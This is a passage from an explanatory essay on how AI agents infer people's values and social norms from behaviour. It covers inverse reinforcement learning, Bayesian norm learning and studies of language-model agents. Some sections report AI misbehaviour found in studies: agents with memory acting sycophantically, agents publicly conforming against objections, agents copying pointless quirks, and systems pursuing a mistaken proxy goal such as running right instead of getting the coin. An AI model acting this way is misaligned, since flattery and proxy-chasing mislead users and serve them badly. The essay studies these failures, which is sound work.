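| Shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can reverse choices |
| Redistribution | Harmless | Can reverse choices | Harmless |

Many methods let the reward depend only on the state and the action, so they average over the possible next states. That average depends on the environment in which the agent calculated it. With these methods, even reward shaping can therefore cause errors in a new environment.

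If a Boltzmann-rational person stays in one setting, the agent can use any reward function that fits their behaviour, because all such functions rank the person's options the same way. A perfectly rational person reveals less. Someone who always books their favourite restaurant never shows which one they like second best, and the agent needs to know this when the favourite is full. Someone who occasionally books one of the others by mistake helps the agent learn the ranking, because they book the better ones more often.

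For new settings, Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing the three differences that don't affect the ranking. At 0 two functions rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits regret, so acting on one function instead of the other can lose only a small part of what is at stake. They found that after any change to the environment, however slight, some of the functions that fit the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart. As with the discount factor, a slight change has this effect only when rewards are extreme. The theorem shows that an estimate isn't guaranteed to work in a new environment, but not that estimates usually fail there.

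Recent work confirms these limits and looks for ways round them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no method of estimation can use behaviour alone to distinguish reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the whole set, under a model close to Boltzmann rationality. Leaving out the time index, it is

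$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] + \nu(s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nu$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $\nu$ gives a reward function that reproduces the behaviour exactly. If $\nu$ is zero everywhere, the reward is just the logarithm of how often the person does something, as if they valued each action for being what they usually do.

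The paper narrows this set by favouring reward functions with a simple structure, such as those with few non-zero entries. Other papers choose a reward function by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that only differences between actions in the same state affect behaviour, so a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, leaves a single answer. This is useful for statistics but doesn't make the answer true, and an agent that ignored this would treat the convention as a fact about its user.

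Evidence from several environments can distinguish between values better than evidence from one. Once the restaurant lets guests choose their tables, a single visit gives evidence of whether a guest prefers the window or the kitchen. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that an estimate will transfer if the environments differ enough that their transition probabilities are linearly independent, even when the reward function remains partly unknown. The varied norms in the bargaining game helped for a similar reason. All of these results assume that the agent knows how the person turns wants into choices.

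### A person who may be irrational

Suppose another user pays £40 a month for the gym and hardly ever goes. A friend might say that this person wants to be fit but overestimates how often they will go. That explanation has two parts, what the person wants and how they fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. It includes all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person if it returns the policy they actually follow.

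Armstrong and Mindermann constructed three pairs that are compatible with any policy whatever. The table sets them beside the friend's explanation.

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic about future evenings | Fitness at a fair price | Help the user go, or cancel |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
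| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Keep paying and leave the evenings free |
| Reversed: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the user does |

Nobody believes the last three rows, but it is hard to say what evidence counts against them. Each produces the same policy as the friend's explanation, so no observation changes the odds between them, as with the restaurant bookings. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if we pair it with the indifferent planner, which ignores its input and returns the observed policy whether the person is said to love opera or hate money.

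Watching the person in more environments helped when the person was rational, but it doesn't help here. A policy already covers what the user would do in every state, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent knows the whole policy. If the user would move house and join a cheaper gym, the indifferent planner produces that behaviour too. The agent could predict the user perfectly and still not know whether to cancel the membership.

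Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In terms of probability, the chance that a reward function leads to a policy is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and the agent can't calculate it without $P(p)$, a view about which planners are plausible in the first place.

### Why half of the worst regret

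To work out how badly an agent could do without such a view, Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result from Everitt and colleagues about agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. They treat human behaviour as the corrupted signal.

The bound follows from the fact that for every reward function that fits, its negative fits too. Take any $R$, and let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the totals of the best and worst policies under it. If the agent's own policy has a total of $V$, its regret is $V_{\max} - V$. If the true reward function is $-R$ instead, every total changes sign and the regret is $V - V_{\min}$. The two regrets add up to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ whatever the agent does, so one of them must be at least half of that. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap between best and worst gives

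$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Suppose keeping the membership is worth 1 to the user and cancelling it is worth −1, or the reverse, and the agent can't tell which. If it keeps or cancels the membership, it could lose 2 points compared with the better choice, which is the largest possible loss. If it can suspend the membership for a value of 0, it loses 1 point either way. Hedging this way halves the worst-case loss, and no other option can reduce it further.

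This bounds the worst case but doesn't measure how likely it is. An agent that gave the reversed reward function a 1% probability would keep the membership and expect to lose only 0.02 points. The 1% is reasonable, but the agent could not have inferred it from the user's behaviour.

### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule would exclude the absurd pairs. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

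A program for any compatible pair can also produce the policy with one short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be, because they need little more than the policy. The indifferent planner, for instance, is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. Armstrong said in a short talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational, so that each decision anyone makes is the best one available.

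The friend's explanation is probably longer, because it has to state which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and some people change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. We can't work out these details from the policy alone, so the right pair must contain extra information.

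This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If the brain does produce behaviour from something like wants and plans, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both, even if that program is long. The indifferent pair has to include the same program, so it would then be slightly longer. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people think this discredits simplicity in physics.

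Armstrong answers that physicists want to predict events, including events in experiments nobody has run, so perfect prediction would complete their task. An agent that knows a person's policy can already predict that person, but must still divide the policy into wants and mistakes. I find no decisive reply to either side, so the conjecture remains open.

The reversed pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the friend's explanation is the simplest of all. Reversing both its planner and its reward function gives a pair that is only a few symbols longer and produces the same policy, but implies that the agent should take the opposite actions. A common way to turn simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so if the reversal added ten bits, the original would be about a thousand times more probable. That advantage depends on the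 programming language, however. In a language with a built-in command to minimise and none to maximise, the reversed pair could be the shorter one.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence. Switching from one language to another changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. Someone could even design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0. They would already have to know the right pair to do this, so the choice of language would be a normative assumption. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

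### Where the missing assumption can come from

Researchers have tried to specify how a person plans by building in known biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who look only a limited number of steps ahead, with the number depending on the situation. It assumes that people pursue the same reward however far ahead they look. This assumption is often sensible, but behaviour can't confirm it. A user who spends freely on holiday may be planning less carefully, or may want different things there.

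*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead takes the reward function as known and estimates which parts of a scene a driver attends to. In a test with 215 simulated combinations of three attentional biases, each with 80 simulated trips through real road scenes, the method recovered the biases reliably. The paper leaves the joint estimation of rewards and biases to future work. Both methods estimate either rewards or biases by assuming the other is known, which works as long as that assumption is correct.

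A program could also learn the planner from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that use cases with known rewards to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. A designer might ask people to find the cheapest flight, record their mistakes, and use these to interpret what they do when nobody has set them a goal. This still assumes that people make the same mistakes in both cases. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn human biases in 2019.

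People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An agent could use these assumptions to reject the absurd explanations of the unused gym membership, as almost everyone would. Cases where people disagree are harder, such as whether someone who keeps working late is ambitious or unable to stop.

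Looking inside the decision process may help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would still have to trust that a variable labelled "cards" stands for cards, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

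### When the model is slightly wrong

In practice every agent uses some model of how people choose, and the model is never exactly right. The reluctant exerciser shows what can follow. Suppose this person's true discount factor is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. The gym route is worth 0.5 and going straight home is worth 2, so the person stops at the gym on about 18% of evenings. The agent knows that the trip to the gym scores −2 and the direct trip home scores 2, but it wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To explain the 18%, it must solve

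$$-2 + 0.9x = 0.5$$

for the good feeling $x$ after exercise. It gets 2.8, when the true figure is 5. The agent has mistaken impatience for a lack of interest in fitness.

The agent's predictions about the gym are still perfect, so nothing in the data reveals the error. It appears when the timing changes. If the user could have the same good feeling immediately at a cost of 4, the user would accept and the agent would decline. No discount factor can show whether the user's impatience is a mistake the agent should correct or part of what the user wants.

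Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong value of $\beta$ and still rank all policies correctly. If the person chooses in some other way, the agent will still find the best policy, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. An agent that assumes perfect rationality has no such leeway. None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states. However small the error, the inferred reward function may lie at least about halfway along the distance scale from the true one, where the two functions rank policies in almost unrelated ways. In the gym example, the damage was limited because the agent already knew two of the three rewards.

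An agent can easily be wrong about which options a person had. It may see that the user booked a distant restaurant and conclude that they dislike the near one, when the near one was full. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic for the estimate of the person's values. The person's beliefs matter too, since a user who wrongly thought the near restaurant was full would have made the same booking. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the reverse problem, in which people want to predict an AI system from its behaviour. It examines which actions remain possible under all the accounts of the system's beliefs that fit that behaviour, rather than settling on one.

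Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have large effects. Someone who picks the bistro over the steakhouse on 50.1% of evenings slightly prefers it, but an agent that records 49.9% will infer the opposite. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards has this problem, but they note that their proof concerns people who are almost indifferent. Such a person loses very little when the agent picks the wrong restaurant.

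Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias in 2021. According to Skalse and Abate, they found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other data, and having agents act conservatively in case the estimate is wrong.

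## How can an agent tell a person's wishes from the norms around them?

A norm is shared, so an agent can learn about it from people other than its user. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) illustrates this with a cafeteria in a foreign country. The tray return is at the far end of the room, and there is no sign to show whether people have to use it. Suppose Ada carries her tray there after lunch. She may like tidying up, or she may be following a rule. Then Ben leaves his tray on the table, and Cleo loudly tells him off.

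### Three people and two trays

Suppose an observer starts by giving the norm a probability of 0.5, and thinks that one person in five likes returning trays. Suppose also that people return their trays with these probabilities:

| | No norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Likes returning trays | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Doesn't like it | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A random customer then returns the tray with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26 if there is no norm, and 0.75 if there is one. After Ada returns hers, Bayes' rule gives

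$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{Ada returns}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.26 \times 0.5} \approx 0.74$$

Ben left his tray, which is evidence against a norm of not leaving trays, because customers leave them with probability 0.25 if the norm exists and 0.74 if it doesn't. Suppose an onlooker like Cleo would rebuke Ben with probability 0.3 if the norm exists and 0.02 if it doesn't.

| Latest observation | Norm exists | Ada likes returning trays |
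|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ada returns her tray | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Ben leaves his | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Cleo rebukes Ben | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The last column keeps changing even though Ada does nothing more. When Ben leaves his tray, a norm becomes a less likely explanation of what Ada did, so her own taste becomes a more likely one. Cleo's rebuke makes a norm more likely again and Ada's taste less likely. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away".

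The rebuke raises the probability of the norm so much because we assumed that people rarely rebuke each other without one, with a probability of only 0.02. That figure is too low if Cleo is a cleaner who is tired of clearing tables. If it were 0.2, the probability of the norm would end at 0.59 instead of 0.94.

Watching more strangers could make the observer certain of the norm, but the probability that Ada likes returning trays would then be 0.25, barely above the starting figure. To learn more, the observer would have to keep watching Ada herself, and they would learn slowly. Each further tray she returns multiplies the odds that she likes returning them by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. In a cafeteria with no norm, each tray would multiply the odds by 9, so one returned tray would provide as much evidence as about seven do here. (Similarly, in the bargaining model, only a change in the norm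 separated a person's values from the weight they gave the norm.) If a norm is so strict that everyone obeys it equally often, the observer can't learn from returned trays who likes returning them.

### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong tested this on 200 people in the United States. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches, unnoticed, and then either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. Some participants estimated the probabilities needed for the calculation, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm of doing so but Bailey didn't want to. For each story, a separate group of about 50 judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. Tan and Ong applied Bayes' rule to the first group's estimates and compared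 the results with the second group's judgements.

They compared three models of how norms cause behaviour, along with two simpler ones that left out either norms or desires.

| Model | Norm affects what people want | Norm affects actions directly | Correlation, trays | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Yes | Yes | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | No | Yes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
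| Desire mediation | Yes | No | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | – | – | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | – | – | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The calculation for Ada used the joint effect model, in which she may return her tray out of duty while wishing she didn't have to. In the desire mediation model, a norm changes what people do only by changing what they want. An agent built on that model would infer from almost every returned tray that the person wanted to return it, so it would rarely recognise reluctant obedience.

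The tray results are mixed. When asked directly, participants said that a norm would change what Bailey wanted, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also said it would change what Bailey did even if Bailey's wants stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation. Yet those two models predicted the other group's judgements best, and the fully connected model did no better than one without norms. Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed too much in how they think about norms. The design also seems to yield only eight average judgements per story, which may be too few for the gap between 0.944 and 0.981 to mean much.

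The models differed more clearly on the littering story. After Avery dropped the paper, desire mediation still gave too high a probability that a norm existed, because it attributed the littering to Avery's desires. Averaged over both stories, the correlations are 0.939 for the fully connected model, 0.931 for joint effect and 0.905 for desire mediation. Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, but they rely more on the direct questions than on these averages.

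A firmer finding is that participants combined evidence from both characters. In both stories, their belief in the norm fell after the violation and rose again after a rebuke. But many participants were sure of the norm before anyone acted, so the study provides less evidence about how people learn unfamiliar norms.

### Learning many rules at once

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn norms by watching others. In their simulation, agents gather apples beside a river, where dirt builds up and slows the apples' growth. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including that agents don't take apples from each other's land, cleaners clean the river, and farmers pay the cleaner. A newcomer has 300 steps to work out which of 68 candidate rules are in force.

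The newcomer treats the others as planners who pursue their own rewards while obeying shared rules. It gives each rule $\nu$ a starting probability of 0.05 and updates it after every action $a$:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\,P_t(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $h$ is the history, and $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone who obeys the rule. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with an added penalty of 1 for breaking a prohibition.

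Suppose an agent can step onto a neighbour's apple or walk past it, and both are equally attractive if no rule forbids taking it. The agent walks past with probability 0.5 without the rule and 0.73 with it, so each time the newcomer sees an agent walk past, its estimate of the odds that the rule exists rises by a factor of 1.46. The newcomer obeys a rule once it estimates the rule's probability at 0.95. Starting from 0.05, this takes 16 such observations, and seeing an agent take the apple cancels between one and two of them.

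Most of the five norms passed the threshold within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions. The farmer's duty to give the cleaner apples was the exception, reaching an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

The newcomer also learned many rules that weren't in force. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. More watching had lowered that share, which was 47% a quarter of the way through. Some false rules came from coincidence. Cleaning kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden. Others came from a mathematical shortcut that updates each rule as if it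 were the only one. Even when a real rule about cleaning at 30% dirt accounted for what people did, the newcomer still counted their behaviour as evidence for a false rule about cleaning at 40%. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes other systems that confirm a suspected norm by checking with other members of the group.

The method also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so the newcomer doesn't have to estimate what each of the others believes about them, which would be much harder. But this means it treats other newcomers as if they knew the norms too. If one of them breaks a norm out of ignorance, the method counts that as evidence against the norm, and if one obeys a rule that doesn't exist, it counts that as evidence for the rule.

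Oldenburg and Tan also ran groups of only learners, which sometimes tried out rules they were unsure of. The groups came to agree on norms, but many of these were useless. A rule against moving while facing east seems to have emerged in six of the 13 runs. (The paper prints 0.46%, but 6/13 is 0.46, so the percent sign is probably a slip.) The researchers attribute the useless norms to the agents' built-in reluctance to break any norm they believe in. Each learner also assumed that the others knew the rules and so mistook their experiments for established practice, which probably contributed. Something similar could happen among personal agents that learn etiquette from one another's bookings.

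Agents had trouble passing on duties that belong to a role. When newcomers replaced old agents that died, the groups kept a prohibition on picking apples where few were left, even with lifespans of 50 steps. But they forgot the duties of cleaners and farmers even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. An agent whose user is about to be best man at a wedding would also have few people in that role to learn from.

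### Language models as newcomers

Most current agents run on language models and don't carry out these calculations explicitly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed such agents in simulated cafés and shops, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who broke the rule was immediately marked with a red cross visible to everyone. After 200 steps of learning, the best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3% of test runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of runs, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule rather than following it.

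The models learned mainly from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, and gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself. In the cafeteria, an agent like this would find out about the tray rule by leaving its user's tray on the table. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

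Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a different error. A newcomer agent joined a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm about how to write, such as including a particular symbol. Individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the norm, and the setups that followed the norm best tended to copy the most quirks. The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave members quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply because the newcomer kept copying the quirks. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

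Li and colleagues saw less of this. They added an irrelevant habit to the background agents in eight settings that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and the model never mistook the habit for the norm, though its score dropped in two of them. The feedback may explain the difference, although the models also differed. In Li's settings, a red cross appears right after the forbidden move, while Wynn's newcomer received only the words "No response" and had to guess which part of its message was at fault. Silence is probably closer to what a personal agent would get after sending a tactless message to its user's colleagues.

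### Following a norm without agreeing with it

An agent can usually establish that a norm exists if it has enough evidence from many people, but it can still miss the norm if people avoid the situations where it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 report that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid having to share their catch. An observer who counted shared meals would have missed the sharing norm, because it led hunters to avoid the occasions for sharing.

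A norm can exist without a particular person agreeing with it. The encyclopedia distinguishes what someone thinks people ought to do from what they believe others think people ought to do, and often only the second belief affects behaviour. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately reject a norm and wrongly believe that most others accept it.

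Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that 87% of 500 young married men in Riyadh privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many of the others in their session agreed. The men don't seem to have answered this way just to be polite, because in a national survey of young married Saudi men, a method that hid individual answers found almost the same support as a direct question (80% against 82%). Yet only 4% of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home, so an agent that observed their households might wrongly conclude that they disapproved of it.

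Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, give a formula that shows why behaviour conceals such disagreement. A person chooses the action $x$ with the highest score:

$$u = bx - c|x| + k_1 yx + k_2 \tilde{y}x$$

For the person who copies colleagues by working overtime, let $x$ be −1 for staying late, 1 for leaving on time, and 0 for avoiding the choice, perhaps by working from home. The person's own attitude is $y$ and their belief about the average attitude of others is $\tilde{y}$, both between −1 and 1. The benefit of leaving on time is $b$, the penalty for taking a side is $c$, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the weights on $y$ and $\tilde{y}$.

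Suppose $b = 0$, $c = 0.3$, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$, and everyone believes that the office favours overtime, with $\tilde{y} = -0.6$. Someone who privately opposes overtime ($y = 0.5$) scores 0.4 for staying late and −1.0 for leaving. A colleague who believes in overtime ($y = -0.5$) scores 1.4 for staying. Both stay, so their behaviour doesn't show that they disagree. If both then learn that the office slightly favours leaving on time ($\tilde{y} = 0.2$), the first goes home on time and the second avoids the choice.

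Bursztyn and colleagues changed such beliefs in an experiment in Riyadh. They told half of the participating men how many others in their session supported women working, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

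Still, about two thirds of the informed men took the gift card. Someone who privately rejects a norm doesn't necessarily want to break it, or want an agent to break it for them. For example, a user who always tips might start using an agent to pay restaurant bills online. The user may think tipping is right, or may tip only because the waiter is watching and be glad to stop. Or they may resent tipping but be mortified if the restaurant remembered them as the customer whose agent didn't tip. Past bills look the same in all three cases, and data on how other diners tip can't show which one applies to this user.

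Telling an agent what the user privately thinks may not be enough either. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave groups of language-model agents private objections to a norm and had them discuss it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors did not oppose the norm in public. Their instructions said that they wanted to fit in and hinted that they were in a minority, but the range was still 52% to 92% when both were removed. These figures count neutral remarks as conforming, so they include agents that were being tactful as well as agents that gave in. An agent that represents its user in a group chat could still end up supporting a plan the user dislikes.

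### Duties to other people

Some norms protect people other than the user. For example, the farmer owes the cleaner for work already done, even if the farmer doesn't feel like paying. If a user asks an agent to hold tables at three restaurants, the agent may be right that the user doesn't care about the two that will stand empty. The user still has a duty to each restaurant unless that restaurant says it doesn't mind. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents taking over human roles may strain and eventually break the norms that people maintain.

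Oldenburg and Tan's agents have a place for such duties because they keep norms apart from wishes. In simplified form, an agent maximises

$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\,C(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

where $R$ is the reward from its own aims, $P(\nu)$ is the probability that the norm exists, $C(\nu)$ is the cost of breaking it, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if the agent has broken it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the three tables are worth 2 points of convenience to the user, and the agent is 90% sure of a norm against holding them. If $C$ is 5, the expected cost is 4.5 and the agent books one table. If the designer sets $C$ to match how much the user cares, it may be 0, and the agent books all three.

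Watching other diners helps an agent estimate $P(\nu)$, but it can't show how much the norm should count against the user's wishes. In the simulation, the researchers simply chose the costs. For a personal agent, this choice is a normative assumption about what the user owes as well as what the user wants.

Penalizing every norm violation heavily would also be a mistake, because some norms are harmful. The encyclopedia describes an account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues in which norms make people accountable to one another, so others may blame those who break them. This fits the restaurant, which loses money on an empty table. But a neighbour might also blame a man whose wife takes a job, so blame alone doesn't show that the user owes anybody anything. An agent needs some view of who is harmed and whether their complaint is fair.

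In the Saudi case, an agent that estimated only a husband's wishes and his neighbours' norms would have left out the wishes of his wife, the person most affected. Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company that offered about 300 women a choice of interviewing people by phone from home or face to face for 20% more pay. Among women who learned how many young married men supported women working, 33% chose the job outside the home, compared with 18% of the rest.

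## What can go wrong when an agent acts on the wrong estimate?

An agent can predict its user's choices for months and still be wrong about what the user wants. If it believes the user likes cheap meals when the user likes short trips, it will keep booking the usual restaurant, which is both cheap and near, and the user will have no reason to complain. The error matters once the two preferences favor different options.

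In the video game CoinRun, the coin that the player must collect is always on the right during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains that an AI system can therefore confuse getting the coin with running to the right. Both goals fit everything it did in training, but if a designer moves the coin, a system that learned to run right will run past it.

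### Why searching for the best option makes errors worse

An agent meets unusual situations both by chance and by searching for the option with the highest estimated score. Suppose again that the user loses a point for every minute of travel and doesn't care about price, while the agent looks for the cheapest meal.

| Options the agent considers | What it books | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The two restaurants on past evenings | £20, 10 minutes away | 0 |
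| The two free tables tomorrow | £18, 40 minutes away | 35 |
| Every restaurant in the city | £6, 80 minutes away | 75 |

The last row assumes that a restaurant five minutes away still has a table. Across a whole city, cheap restaurants are often far away, and the cheapest dinner may well be somewhere the user would never go. A more thorough search therefore leaves this user worse off.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied systems that learn a reward function from people's preferences. They found that when a system optimised a mistaken reward function, its behaviour moved away from the situations in the training data. It then scored well on the learned function but badly on the true one. Irrelevant features in the data, mistakes in people's stated preferences and facts hidden from the system all made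 such errors more likely.

Searching more widely can still help if the errors are random. Suppose each option's estimated score is its true score plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. Among 100 options, the one with the highest estimate will look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average, but half of that advantage will be error. The user still gets an option about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, compared with about 2.5 for the best available. An agent that ignores travel makes a systematic error, so a wider search may not help the user.

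### Traits an agent may acquire

If an agent keeps acting on a mistaken estimate, the mistake becomes a lasting trait. Three such traits follow from the kinds of ambiguity described so far.

| Mistake | What the agent observes | What it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a habit as a wish | The user catches the 7:10 train because work starts at eight | Books the 7:10 for a day at the seaside |
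| Treating a means as an end | The user saves £500 a month for a house | Advises against buying the house, because it would use up the savings |
| Treating compliance as approval | The user gives to every office collection while colleagues watch | Sets up a monthly donation |

An agent with a memory may also apply a user's real preference to a request it doesn't fit. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that relies on the stored preference may suggest fast tracks.

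Feng and colleagues gave four language models a request and a stored preference, and told them to judge whether the preference applied. When the right answer was to ignore it, people did so 86% of the time and the models between 6% and 38%, with GPT-5 at 12%. With three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them in 75% of cases and GPT-5 in almost none. The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at this, but the evidence is thin. The pattern holds for the three larger models on single preferences, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score of all.

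Stored beliefs can cause a similar problem. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents without a memory failed 19.3% of tests for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they shouldn't. Agents with a memory failed roughly 37.5% to 44.9%. The paper suggests that an agent may treat a user's belief as a preference to reinforce, even when the task calls for a balanced answer.

### Alice's vegetables

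The error that researchers have studied in most detail is mistaking means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

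Philosophers call something a person wants for its own sake a terminal goal, and something they want because it leads to a terminal goal an instrumental one. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health. If the only alternative is ordinary ice cream, an assistant that mistakes eating vegetables for a terminal goal will still serve her the right dish. Once healthy ice cream becomes available, the assistant will keep serving her vegetables, even though she dislikes them and no longer needs to choose them for her health.

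Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which this fault leads to the worst possible result, even though we might expect an agent that values the steps towards a goal to at least take them. The example has three abstract states, which we can illustrate with a user's holidays.

An ordinary week scores 0. Planning a holiday is tedious and scores −1 a week. The holiday lasts a week and scores 20, and then ordinary weeks resume. In any ordinary week, the user has a 1 in 50 chance of being able to get time off and start planning. Once planning begins, the agent can either book the holiday or keep comparing hotels.

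If the agent books promptly, an average cycle has 50 ordinary weeks, one week of planning and one week of holiday. Suppose the agent's proxy is correct except that it gives a planning week 1 point instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True score per week | Proxy score per week |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for one week, then books | (20 − 1)/52 ≈ 0.37 | (20 + 1)/52 ≈ 0.40 |
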